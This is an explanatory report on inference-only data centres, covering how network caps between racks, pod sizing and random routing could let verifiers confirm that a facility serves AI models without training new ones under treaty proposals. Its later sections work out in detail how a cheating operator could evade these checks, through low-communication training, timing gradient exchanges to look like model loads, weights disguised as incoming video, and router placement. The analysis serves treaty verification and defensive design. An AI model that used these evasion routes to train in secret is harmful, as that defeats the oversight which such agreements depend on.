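# Inference-only data centres: building and certifying facilities that can run AI models but not train them

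## What an inference-only data centre is, and how inference differs from training

An inference-only data centre is a facility that can run existing AI models but cannot usefully train new ones, and whose limits an outsider can check without trusting the operator. Inference means running a finished model on inputs to get outputs, such as an answer to a customer's question or an image. Training means changing the model itself. Today the same chips do both jobs, often in the same building. Engineers have proposed enforcing the limit through the network between racks of chips, through a record of traffic that inspectors partly re-run, or through the chip itself. Most of this work dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it is small prototypes and designs on paper.

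Such a facility is needed when somebody has promised not to train AI models. A government that has agreed to stop building larger models still wants its hospitals and firms to use the models they have, and its rival wants proof that the chips running those models do nothing else. A regulator could demand the same proof from a company. The operator is the party that runs the facility and must prove that it does no training. The verifier is the party that checks this claim without relying on the operator's word.

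Two published plans rely on this kind of proof. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Plan A begins with a pause on new training runs while data centres keep serving existing models; training resumes later under joint rules. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced *AI 2040* that July, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. The other plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants superintelligence halted, possibly for decades. The treaty, set out in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban any training run above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP,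 the basic steps of a chip's arithmetic) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitors would first establish whether chips are running existing models or training new ones.

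As of early December 2026, no law or international agreement appears to require an inference-only facility, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist. The tools are not ready either, although the United Nations' advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of computing power between training and inference among the things that can be verified "today or in the near future". David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, a survey by a self-described non-expert, judges that the technology is not ready to deploy and that a treaty to pause training now would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down. Better tools would let them turn back on, which is why Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about Plan A, list "inference-only retrofit kits" among the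 things for hardware engineers to build.

### Weights, gradients and racks

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model used as the worked example below, has 671 billion of them. Text enters the model as tokens, each a short word or a piece of one. In a forward pass, the chip multiplies the numbers that represent those tokens by the weights of the first layer, feeds the result to the second layer, and so on until the last layer produces a probability for each possible next token. To write an answer, the machine repeats the forward pass, adding one token each time, without changing the weights.

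Training begins with a forward pass too. The training program then scores the output, usually by comparing the predicted token with the real one. Next comes the backward pass, in which the program works back through the layers to calculate how the error would change if each weight went up slightly. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass and produces one number per weight, called the gradient. A program called the optimiser then uses the gradients to adjust every weight slightly. That completes one step, and a large run takes many thousands of steps. Most optimisers also store data for each weight, called the optimiser state, which is typically a running average of its past gradients and another of their squares.

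A model as large as DeepSeek-R1 does not fit on one accelerator (a chip specialised for AI computation, such as a GPU). Operators therefore mount accelerators in racks, with 72 to a rack in one common design, and connect those in each rack with very fast links. Two further networks connect the racks. The back-end network is fast and lets many racks work on a single computation, while the slower front-end network carries requests, answers and the occasional model file. Several of the proposals treat a group of accelerators, usually called a pod and often consisting of one rack, as a unit with fast links inside and restricted links outside.

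The back-end network matters so much because developers speed up training by running many copies of the model at once, each on its own group of chips and with a different batch of text. Each copy computes different gradients, so at every step the copies have to combine them before the optimiser acts, so that all of them receive the same update. Copies that serve customers don't need to combine results, because their computations are independent. One can draft a contract while another debugs a program.

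### Memory and communication

Serving a model takes much less memory than training it. In 8-bit form, a common choice for serving, each weight takes one byte, so DeepSeek-R1 needs about 671 gigabytes. A standard training setup needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise master copy, and four for each of the two running averages the optimizer keeps. Some setups drop the master copy and store everything else in 16-bit form, which reduces the total to about eight bytes. Training DeepSeek-R1 would therefore take 5.4 to 10.7 terabytes, not counting the intermediate results needed to compute the gradients.

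An operator can close much of the roughly tenfold gap in memory between serving and training. Besides the weights, serving machines hold a cache of intermediate results for every conversation in progress, and with thousands of users at once this cache can take up a great deal of memory. An operator that stopped serving customers could use that memory for gradients and optimiser state. It could also train a smaller model, since memory just large enough to serve one model is enough to train another a tenth the size.

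Communication separates the two activities far more sharply. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, work the sum for DeepSeek-R1. At two bytes per gradient, the 671 billion gradients come to 1.342 terabytes, and each copy of the model must both send and receive that amount at every step. If a step lasts ten seconds, which they consider a reasonable order of magnitude, the traffic averages a little over 2.6 × 10^11 bytes per second. They round this down to 10^11. For inference, they take a throughput of 10,000 tokens per second per GPU, at the high end for this model on existing hardware, and two bytes per token. A group of 72 GPUs then exchanges

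72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

with the outside world. Training therefore needs about 100,000 times more communication. Seen from the cheat's side, a link that carried only the inference traffic would need about eleven days to send the gradients from a single ten-second step.

The two authors say both figures are rough, but even if each were off by a factor of ten in the direction that narrows the gap, the ratio would still be 1,000. They also measured a large gap on real machines, though only on two linked servers with four older GPUs in total. Training averaged about 1 gigabyte per second and inference about 10 kilobytes per second.

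This calculation assumes a training run that updates every weight and pools gradients at every step. Methods that pool only once in several hundred steps, or that adjust a small fraction of the weights, send far less data, and how far such methods can go is one of the main disputes in this field. A pod used for inference also has to load the model when it starts up, which brings in hundreds of gigabytes in one burst that looks nothing like customer traffic. But that burst flows in one direction and happens rarely, whereas gradients flow both ways at every step.

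A pod's memory limits the size of the model it can train by itself, and communication between pods limits how well several can train together.

### What exactly the operator is claiming

"This facility only does inference" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

It is very hard to make a facility with general-purpose accelerators incapable of any training, because the backward pass uses the same operations as the forward pass. For example, a layer might multiply an input x by a weight matrix W to give y = Wx. In the backward pass, the chip takes the error signal g from the layer above and computes Wᵀg, which it passes to the layer below, and gxᵀ, which is the gradient for W. Both are matrix multiplications, and the chip is good at inference because it does these quickly. The optimiser adds only a few simple operations per weight. Anyone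 who can program the chip can therefore train on it, and even a single accelerator can train a small model. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list this among the drawbacks of their own approach, which limits traffic between groups of chips and so does not prevent training within one group.

A more modest claim is that the facility cannot efficiently train a model larger than those it serves. The physical differences do support this claim, because a larger model would not fit in one pod's memory and would have to be spread over several pods with poor links between them. Efficiency here is usually measured by the slowdown factor, which is how many times more accelerator-hours a training run needs with the restrictions than without them.

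Whether the modest claim is enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Suppose that each of the 72 accelerators in a rack sustains 10^15 operations per second, a reasonable round figure for recent hardware. Without sending any gradients outside, the rack would reach MIRI's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in less than two days and its absolute ban at 10^24 in a little over five months. It could match the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate that Scher and colleagues use, in under two years. For a treaty with thresholds that low, weak links between racks would not be enough on their own; the pods would also have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to look inside them. A treaty aimed at much larger runs could tolerate training on this scale.

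In the last version, the facility runs only models on an agreed list. Traffic volumes cannot confirm this, because two models of similar size send out similar numbers of tokens. Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept that their method cannot tell inference on one from inference on the other. A verifier has to examine the content of the traffic, for instance by having a sample of recorded computations rerun. The list also covers cases that a limit on training misses, such as a forbidden model that the operator trained elsewhere and brought in to serve. A check of every computation on every chip would also rule out training, because no training program would be on the list, but a check by sampling could miss some training.

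### An operator that cheats only when it expects to get away with it

Most designs assume an opponent with very great abilities. The operator may be a state. It has physical possession of the machines, and it can rehearse its tricks in secret on copies of the verifier's equipment. About the opponent's nerve the designers assume something milder: the operator wants to remain in the agreement, or to seem to, and so it cheats only if it expects to escape detection. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell named this figure the covert adversary. Cheating deters itself when

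probability of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain.

An operator who trains models covertly is much easier to guard against than a burglar, because the operator must escape detection every time, whereas a burglar needs to get through only once. Random checks are well suited to exposing a serious training run because it is long and repetitive. Suppose the checks have only a 1% chance of exposing any one illicit job, and the operator needs 500 such jobs to train anything worthwhile. If the checks are independent, the operator has about a 0.7% chance (0.99^500) of completing them all undetected.

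The argument assumes that a failed check means the operator has been caught cheating, but a check may also fail because a cosmic ray flipped a bit or the checking software has a bug. An operator that can explain away each alarm as a fault has less reason to fear alarms, while a verifier that treats every fault as a violation will soon destroy the treaty. Both sides would need to measure the ordinary error rate beforehand and agree on a sequence of investigations that ends in a verdict. The model also leaves out open violations. If a state expels the inspectors and reconnects the cables, checks on the running facility can alert other countries but cannot stop the state.

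The operator may also distrust the verifier, who could use monitoring equipment to steal the data centre's trade secrets, customers' conversations or model weights. So neither side can simply install a monitoring device and ask the other to trust it. Reports from the operator's own software are even less reliable as evidence. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because it runs on machines that the operator controls.

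### Why a thousandfold slowdown is a natural target

If restrictions can slow training in a monitored facility but never make it impossible, designers need some idea of how slow is slow enough. One benchmark is the amount of unmonitored compute, meaning chips that the verifier does not know of or cannot inspect. No inspectorate will find every accelerator in the world, and a cheat can train at full speed on unmonitored chips. Once the monitored facilities add less to a secret project than those chips already supply, further restrictions make little difference.

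Let u be the unmonitored share of the world's compute and s the slowdown factor everywhere else. The most that cheats could bring to bear on training, as a share of the total, is

u + (1 − u)/s.

The two terms are about equal when s is 1/u. With u at 0.1%, that means a slowdown of about 1,000. The figure of 0.1% comes from the Plan A authors, but it is the optimistic end of their 80% confidence interval. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives their estimate that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which leaves 1.5% hidden. In the branch of the scenario that includes a covert project, the project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s against some 200 million worldwide, or 0.25%. The formula gives these results for the highest and lowest of the three shares:

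| Slowdown in monitored facilities | Compute available for illicit training if 0.1% is hidden | If 1.5% is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 10.1% | 11.4% |
| 100-fold | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.11% | 1.5% |

A thousandfold slowdown is thus the right target if the search for hidden chips has gone very well. If it has gone less well, a hundredfold slowdown provides most of the benefit, and effort is better spent on finding chips than on restricting the monitored racks further. The formula is crude because it assumes that every operator in the world cheats at once and treats hidden and monitored chips separately, although a cheat might do better by using the monitored chips to generate training data for the hidden ones.

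By the same measure, record-keeping without physical limits would be a weak ban on training. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who also co-wrote Plan A, propose that AI companies log every job and publish how they divide their compute between research and serving customers. They think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. That may be enough to slow the industry gradually, but a company that trained on 6% of its chips at full speed would be slowed by a factor of only about 17.

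Any such target has to slow training while largely sparing inference, because slowing both a thousandfold would amount to a shutdown. The protection also weakens as training methods improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, they would cancel a thousandfold slowdown in a little over six years. If they cut it tenfold each year, they would do so in three. The MIRI draft would restrict research on such algorithms for this reason.

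## Limiting the network between racks

The simplest design for an inference-only facility removes the fast network that training needs and inference can mostly do without. Each pod of accelerators keeps its fast internal links, but the operator removes or throttles every link that leaves the pod. Inspectors check the cables and count the bytes that cross the slow links. They never need to see a model, a program or a customer's question, and the operator may encrypt this traffic because only its volume matters.

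Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, introduced the idea in 2024 as the "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but cannot easily be networked with other chips. Manufacturers would build the restriction into new chips, so it would not cover those already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes putting the restriction in the networking equipment instead, so that operators could retrofit existing data centres, but inspectors would need to be able to enter the building.

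Scher and Thiergart's version uses a physical switch that sets a pod's communication speed to either the usual 400 gigabits per second or 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. Cameras monitor the switch, and inspectors make random visits to look for extra cables. A smuggled radio as fast as a 5G phone could carry about 500 times the permitted traffic, so each pod might also need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Operators could remove these limits quickly. That would be convenient if large training runs later became safe, but it also makes the restriction easy to break after a change of government. Scher and Thiergart cite the American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as a precedent.

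### From a traffic estimate to a cap

To find a suitable limit, Scher and Thiergart started from Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion weights. Meta did most of the training on 128 H100s per copy of the model, so Scher and Thiergart set the pod at that size. The gradients, at two bytes each, total about 810 gigabytes. A training step took 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send and receive roughly 131 gigabytes per second. For inference they chose the most demanding case, a pod that does almost nothing but read prompts. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to cover Llama's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. Meta reported about 5,000 tokens per second on 16 GPUs, so a pod of 128 would take in 85 kilobytes per second, while a training pod needs about 1.5 million times that rate.

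A cheat, though, would use a training method that needs less communication. From published work on such methods, the two authors guessed that copies of the model could exchange updates 100 times less often and compress them 100-fold, which would lower the required bandwidth to 13.1 megabytes per second. They wanted training to run about 100 times slower than even this method would allow, so they set the cap at 125 kilobytes per second. That is only one and a half times what an honest operator needs, so most of the original gap between the bandwidth needs of training and inference is gone. They offer the numbers as an illustration, and the assumed 10,000-fold reduction is a large source of error.

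Instead of sharing gradients, an operator could spread training over several pods by giving each pod a few layers of one very deep model and passing the intermediate results along the chain. For each token, this takes far less traffic than a full set of gradients. Scher and Thiergart considered 128 pods and a model designed to send little data, with only 5,000 numbers per token passing from one layer to the next. At two bytes per number, a link of 125 kilobytes per second carries 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, the chain would process only 1,250 tokens per second, about 2,000 times fewer than Meta's cluster did. But the protection weakens as the cap rises. At 10 megabytes per second, with the same compression, the chain would be only 26 times slower than Meta's cluster.

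### Why removing the back-end network is not enough

Plan A would have operators physically remove the back-end network. It is easy to check that the cables are gone, and most inference would continue as before because prompts and answers travel over the front-end network.

The front-end network is fast too. In current Nvidia systems, the back-end network between servers gives each GPU 50 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 inside a rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*. That makes 3.6 terabytes per second for a rack of 72 GPUs. A rough estimate for the front-end network is 1 terabyte per second per rack, a little over a quarter as much. DeepSeek-R1's gradients, at 1.342 terabytes, would take 0.4 seconds to send over the back-end network and 1.3 seconds over the front-end one. If a training step takes ten seconds, removing the back-end network slows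 training by about a tenth, or not at all if the program sends some gradients while it is still calculating others.

So the front-end network needs its own cap, which accounts for nearly all of the slowdown. Removing the back-end network is still worthwhile because it leaves inspectors with one network to police instead of two. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer combines the steps a little differently. The operator would replace the fast cables between racks with copper ones that run at ordinary internet speeds, say 100 megabytes per second. At that speed, DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take almost four hours to send. Simple devices attached to the cables would then check that traffic stays below a much lower limit, and Clymer suggests 100 kilobytes per second.

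### A prototype on four GPUs

Until 2026 the argument rested on calculations like these. In July of that year Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a working version, with code, on two rented servers. A 100 gigabit (12.5 gigabyte) per second Ethernet link connected the servers, each of which had two A100s, GPUs one generation older than the H100. A small program on each server read the network card's counters and sent them to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic exceeded a threshold.

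They then ran training jobs, which an inspector would want to catch, and inference jobs, which an inspector should let through. The training jobs used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion weights, and a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, which uses only some of its weights for each token. The inference jobs answered text prompts, generated 1,024-by-1,024-pixel images, and made five-second videos.

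| Job | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Training, either model | 2–3 gigabytes per second |
| Text inference | about 10 kilobytes per second |
| Image generation | peaks near 700 kilobytes per second |
| Video generation | short bursts, less traffic overall than images |

Video needed less communication than images because each clip takes so long to compute. Based on these results, they propose a hard cap of 1 megabyte per second between servers. A full set of gradients for the 8-billion-weight model is 16 gigabytes, which would take about four and a half hours to send at that speed. The 400 steps of their Llama run would take at least 74 days.

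The separation looks very clean partly because of the jobs chosen. In the training runs, each GPU stored only a fraction of the model and fetched the rest from the others on every forward pass, so weights crossed the link as well as gradients. Someone cheating who knew about the cap would not train this way, though the two also tried one low-communication method, which their alarm detected. The inference comparison between text, images and video used only one request every two seconds. With answers of about 500 words, that is a few hundred tokens per second for a whole server, whereas they assume up to 10,000 tokens per second per GPU for production hardware. A busy server would produce much more traffic than the one they tested.

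The meters run on machines that the operator controls, and they measure traffic only on the main network card and the connection between GPUs inside each server, not on the management network that every data centre also has. They take a reading only every 15 seconds, so an operator could avoid the speed alarm by sending data between readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore added a second alarm for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. This limit is tighter than the proposed cap, since 2 gigabytes an hour averages 556 kilobytes per second. A server generating images at 700 kilobytes per second for a full hour would set off the alarm. A hard cap avoids the sampling problem because the link can never exceed it.

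An enforced cap needs a device that the operator's own software cannot override. Amodo, an engineering firm, has prototyped one that limits the bandwidth of each tray, a shelf of a rack that holds four GPUs in one common Nvidia design. The prototype uses data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor and memory. A DPU can hold traffic to a set rate however much data the server behind it sends. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention this work only briefly, to support the viability of their own approach.

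Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* reports that when the firm used one of these cards to fingerprint all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link, the card's dedicated hardware managed about 162 gigabits per second. This result is no reason to doubt that a card could limit bandwidth, which is a much lighter job because it doesn't require processing the contents. A more serious concern is that a DPU is a programmable computer, and the verifier would have to be sure that nobody had reprogrammed it. A link that is physically incapable of high speed would be easier to trust, but ordinary Ethernet cables carry at least a gigabit per second, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's cap. They expect that someone will need to build new hardware, which they estimate would take less than two years.

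### How much text a rack needs

The published caps range from 100 kilobytes to 125 megabytes per second, partly because of disagreement about how much traffic inference produces. For text, the required bandwidth is the number of accelerators times the tokens each handles per second times the bytes per token. A token takes about two bytes, since a vocabulary of 128,000 requires 17 bits, and compression could reduce this. The number of tokens per second is much harder to estimate.

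Clymer estimated the traffic per rack from Google's total traffic. Google processed 480 trillion tokens a month and had computing power equal to roughly 3 million H100s, or 30,000 racks of 100. The post mistakenly gives the result as 12 billion tokens per second per rack. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the correct figure is about 6,000. At about three bytes per token, this still supports the post's conclusion of roughly 20 kilobytes per second, and a cap of 100 kilobytes per second seems to leave a comfortable margin.

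But this figure is an average over the whole fleet, and it assumes that every chip Google owns spends all its time serving language models. If only a tenth of them did, each of those racks would need 200 kilobytes per second, twice the proposed cap. Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 85 kilobytes per second is a better guide to a pod running at full capacity, but it is based on H100s and a 2024 model. For a rack of 72 current GPUs running DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes per second, which exceeds their own cap of 1 megabyte per second.

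The cap was meant for a server with two GPUs, so the two figures don't quite contradict each other. At the same allowance per GPU, a rack of 72 would get 36 megabytes per second. Comparisons between the proposals have to account for the number of GPUs each limit covers. Scher and Thiergart allow about 1 kilobyte per second per GPU, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin allow 500 kilobytes.

The table applies each cap to the same rack of 72 GPUs. A commentary on Plan A suggests one of the caps, 10 megabytes per second. Another, 125 megabytes (1 gigabit) per second, comes from Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, whose design relies on small pods as well as slow links.

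| Cap per second | Proposed by | Share of full-speed text traffic that fits | Time to load DeepSeek-R1 (671 GB) | Time to send its gradients once (1.342 TB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB | Clymer | 7% | 78 days | 155 days |
| 125 KB | Scher and Thiergart | 9% | 62 days | 124 days |
| 1 MB | Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 69% | 8 days | 16 days |
| 10 MB | a commentary on Plan A | all | 19 hours | 37 hours |
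| 125 MB | Lucid Computing | all | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |

For a modern rack that serves only text, a cap of 2 to 10 megabytes per second looks about right. The two lowest caps would leave most of that rack idle. They would make sense for slower hardware or smaller pods, or if governments were willing to give up capacity for security.

Faster hardware also narrows the range of workable caps from the other end. If Scher and Thiergart's 10,000-fold reduction for low-communication training is applied to DeepSeek-R1, with a ten-second step, a cheat would need about 13 megabytes per second. A cap of 1.4 megabytes per second, just enough for honest text traffic, would then slow training about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold they aimed for. This estimate depends heavily on whether the reduction is realistic for a large model, which nobody has shown.

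The bandwidth a rack needs also depends on how its servers package their text. Chatbots usually display an answer word by word. If a server sends each token separately, each one travels in an Ethernet packet that takes up at least 84 bytes on the wire, according to Amodo Design. At 720,000 tokens per second, the rack would then send out 60 megabytes per second, almost all of it overhead. Operators can avoid most of this overhead by bundling many users' tokens into one packet before they leave the rack, which adds a slight delay. A cap of a few megabytes per second would require such bundling.

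### Pictures, agents and caches

Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that image and video generation would not exceed the limit. That holds on their servers, where even peak image traffic was about 3,000 times lower than training traffic. A larger installation would have more trouble staying within the limit. A rack of 72 GPUs, each generating images as fast as the two they tested, would send out about 25 megabytes per second, and newer chips generate images faster than A100s. Stronger image compression would help, but a cap that suits text would still slow a rack full of image generators. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recommend setting the limit according to the kind of work each cluster does.

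Incoming pictures may be the bigger problem. A computer-use agent is a model that operates a computer by looking at the screen. Suppose each agent receives a 200-kilobyte screenshot every five seconds. A thousand agents on one rack would then bring in 40 megabytes per second. A thousand live video streams, perhaps from robots, would bring in 500 megabytes per second if each ran at half a megabyte per second. These figures are illustrative, but both are far above any cap designed for text.

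Scher and Thiergart suggest several solutions. One is for most pods to handle only text, with extra oversight for the few that work with other media. Another is to limit only the data leaving a pod, so that models can take any input but output only text. This would stop a pod from sending out its gradients quickly, but a hidden data centre could still do the training and send new weights into the monitored racks disguised as video. At 500 megabytes per second, all of DeepSeek-R1 would arrive in 22 minutes. A high limit on incoming data therefore needs to be combined with some check on what the data is.

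Ordinary text serving can also exceed the cap. Some operators process the prompt on one set of machines and generate the answer on another, so they have to move the conversation's cache of intermediate results between them. In recent large models, this cache takes up tens of kilobytes per token, compared with two bytes for the token itself. At 30 kilobytes per token, a 10,000-token conversation has a 300-megabyte cache. Moving it would take 40 minutes at 125 kilobytes per second, five minutes at 1 megabyte per second, and 30 seconds at 10 megabytes per second.

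No customer would wait that long, so the operator would have to rewrite the serving software to keep each conversation inside one rack. That seems feasible, though it is uncertain how much efficiency would be lost. The alternative is to keep the back-end links within groups of a few racks and cut the links between groups. Caches can then move freely within a group, but the operator can also train on the whole group, which has several times the memory and computing power of a single rack.

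### Loading the model

Every tight cap needs an exception for loading the model. Scher and Thiergart found that Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to transfer at 125 kilobytes per second. The permitted jobs in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype also exceeded the 1-megabyte limit when the model loaded.

Scher and Thiergart would turn the switch to its fast position periodically, for example once every 48 hours. At 50 gigabytes per second, DeepSeek-R1 would load in 13 seconds. If the link works in both directions, a full set of gradients at one byte each could be sent out in the same time. An operator could let every pod train on its own for two days and combine the results each time the switch opened. With ten-second steps, the pods would exchange results about once every 17,000 steps. Published low-communication methods exchange updates every few hundred steps and would probably not work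 well with intervals so much longer. Even so, allowing unrestricted traffic during the window removes much of the protection the cap was meant to provide.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin list looser remedies, such as judging traffic by its total over a longer period or excusing rare bursts. Both are easy to put in place, but a cheat can get around either by timing the exchange of updates to look like a model being loaded. They also describe a stricter procedure, in which the operator first copies the weights to a server that the verifier trusts, and the weights go on to the pod only after the server confirms that the model is allowed. Clymer similarly proposes a fast channel that carries only models from an approved list and doesn't count towards the cap.

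Loading a model needs fast traffic only into the pod, so the fast channel can be built to carry nothing out. Gradients would then have to leave through the slow link, and merged weights from a secret training run could not come back through the fast one, because they would not match any model on the agreed list. The drawback is that the system has to do more than count bytes. It also needs that list of models and someone to run a server that handles some of the operator's most valuable secrets.

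An operator who rarely changes models may not need a fast channel. At 10 megabytes per second, DeepSeek-R1 takes 19 hours to load, which is tolerable once a month but not after every crash. Disks inside the pod would let the pod restart without using the network, but the operator could also use them to store the results of secret training.

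## Sizing pods so that a larger model does not fit

A slow link between pods hampers training most when the model is too big for any one pod. Pods that each hold a complete copy of the model can train separately and exchange updates only occasionally. If the model has to span several pods, each pod needs the others' results for every token it trains on, and those results have to pass through the slow links. In 2026 Lucid Computing published a design called "traffic shaping" that relies on this difference. Its pods are just big enough to serve the largest permitted model, so a much larger one doesn't fit in a single pod.

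Lucid, a start-up, has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells verification technology, chiefly hardware-backed evidence of where a model ran. It had fifteen staff when it raised $13 million in November 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Nobody had built or attacked the design when Lucid published it. Anthropic's Claude, an AI research tool, generated the appendix that contains the calculations. The arithmetic is mostly correct, but some of the assumptions are doubtful.

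Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a plan to install a traffic shaper and random routing on two servers, each with eight H100s, at a government-funded research institute. The institute will choose the attacks without showing them to the company, which has promised to publish the results even if they are bad. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026. A test on two servers can show whether the equipment blocks excess traffic, but not how well random routing works among a hundred or more pods, the number the calculations assume.

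### How the design works

The operator first divides the data centre into pods. For a permitted model with 6 trillion weights, Lucid uses one rack of 72 GPUs, the GB200 NVL72, as a pod. Nvidia lists this rack with 13.4 terabytes of fast GPU memory and 17 terabytes attached to its ordinary processors (CPUs). In 8-bit form, the model takes up 6 terabytes of the GPU memory, leaving about 7 for customers' conversations. A secret model ten times as large, with 60 trillion weights, would need 480 terabytes for training even at only eight bytes per weight. That would fill the GPU memory of 36 pods, or the combined GPU and CPU memory of 16.

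At the edge of each pod, a device called a traffic shaper limits the outside link to 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) per second in each direction, averaged over a minute. If neither side trusts the other's equipment, each can put its own shaper on the same cable, one after the other.

Every request then goes through a router that picks a pod at random. Pods can't contact one another directly, and users can't choose a pod. Answers return to whoever sent the request, so a cheat can easily collect results from the pods but would struggle to deliver them to the particular pod that needs them next.

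Besides the usual cameras and surprise visits, inspectors would open the machines at least once to look for undeclared network parts.

### Deriving the cap

To set the cap, Lucid estimated the most traffic that an honest pod could need. For incoming data, the limit is how fast the rack can read prompts. At half its advertised top speed, the rack performs 3.6 × 10^17 operations per second. The permitted model uses 400 billion of its weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so the rack can read

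3.6 × 10^17 / (2 × 4 × 10^11) = 450,000 tokens per second.

At four bytes of text per token, that is 1.8 megabytes per second. Encryption, web headers and repeat transmissions might triple it to 5 or 6 megabytes per second. Images take 50 to 150 bytes for each token the model reads, so a pod that handles mostly images could take in 30 to 60 megabytes per second. Outgoing traffic is lighter, since the rack can generate about 100,000 tokens per second. That is 1 or 2 megabytes per second of text, or perhaps 10 if customers want embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The cap of 125 megabytes per second is about twice the largest of these figures.

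Allowing enough bandwidth for images weakens the design considerably, because the slowdown in training is inversely proportional to the bandwidth cap. A text-only pod could manage with a cap of 12.5 megabytes per second, about twice what it needs, and a cheat's training would then run ten times slower than in the examples below.

### The slowdown formula

Most ways of training the 60-trillion-weight model across these pods are far too slow to be practical. If each pod stored a share of the weights and fetched the rest as needed, it would have to receive about 120 terabytes per training step. The transfer would take eleven days, and the computing about nine seconds. Pooling gradients at every step would take more than seven hours each time.

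A cheat would do better with a pipeline, the chain of pods in which each holds one group of layers, or stage, and passes its intermediate results to the next. In the backward pass, the error signals return the same way. With S stages, each token therefore causes 2(S − 1) transfers. Several pods hold copies of each stage and must average their weights occasionally, but Lucid treats that as free, in the cheat's favour. The slowdown factor is then at least

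I = t × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × B)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | slowdown factor | the result |
| t | tokens per second that each pod could train on with no network limit | 12,000 |
| S | number of stages | 16 |
| b | bytes per token in each transfer | 32 KB (16,384 numbers of two bytes each) |
| f | share of pods that hold the stage a message needs to reach | 1/16 |
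| B | cap on the pod's link | 125 MB per second |

To train at full speed, each pod would have to receive 12,000 × 30 × 32,000 bytes, or 11.5 gigabytes, per second. The cap allows 1/92 of that. Random routing slows training further because only one pod in 16 holds the right stage. A message therefore needs 16 attempts on average, and each failed attempt uses part of another pod's allowance. Together, the cap and random routing slow training by a factor of 92 × 16, or about 1,500. If the cheat can compress the intermediate results fourfold, the slowdown falls to a factor of about 370.

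A training run on 40 trillion tokens would occupy 440 unrestricted pods for three months. Slowed by a factor of 370, the same run would take about four years on 10,000 pods, or 720,000 GPUs. Even this estimate may be too favourable to a cheater, because the published results for compression this strong come from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on models with at most 1.5 billion weights. Such compression may not work when training a huge model from scratch.

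### How far the factor can fall

The formula gives quite different results for other hardware and other secret models. The first two rows of this table and Lucid's range in the last row come from Lucid Computing. The third and fourth rows apply the same formula to new cases.

| Case | Slowdown | With fourfold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1,500 | 370 |
| No usable CPU memory in the pod | 7,800 | 1,960 |
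| Newer rack with 37 TB of memory | 960 | 240 |
| Secret model of 12 trillion weights, twice the permitted size | 290 | 73 |
| Main example without the routing penalty | 92 | 23 |

Nvidia lists the newer rack, the GB300 NVL72, with 37 terabytes of fast memory. More memory per pod means fewer stages and a better chance of reaching the right one. Undeclared disks would help a cheat in the same way, though they are slower. Removing most of the CPU memory would help the verifier by raising the factor about fivefold. An honest operator might have little need for that memory, since its main use in serving would be to keep old conversations ready, and random routing sends the next request elsewhere.

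All these figures may be double what they should be, because the appendix takes the rack's top speed to be 720 × 10^15 operations per second. Nvidia notes that such figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips multiplications by zero and that ordinary training doesn't use. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA · Blackwell* gives a speed without sparsity, which works out to half as much per rack. With t at 6,000, the main example falls to about 740, or 185 with compression. The correction also halves the number of prompts an honest pod can read, so the verifier could halve the cap to restore the original factor.

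Random routing is the weakest part. If the operator chooses which pods sit behind each router, it can put all the pods that hold one stage behind the same router. Every message then arrives somewhere useful, f rises to 1, and the slowdown drops to about 25 to 220, depending on the number of stages and the compression. At a slowdown of 25, the fleet of 10,000 pods would finish its run in a little over three months.

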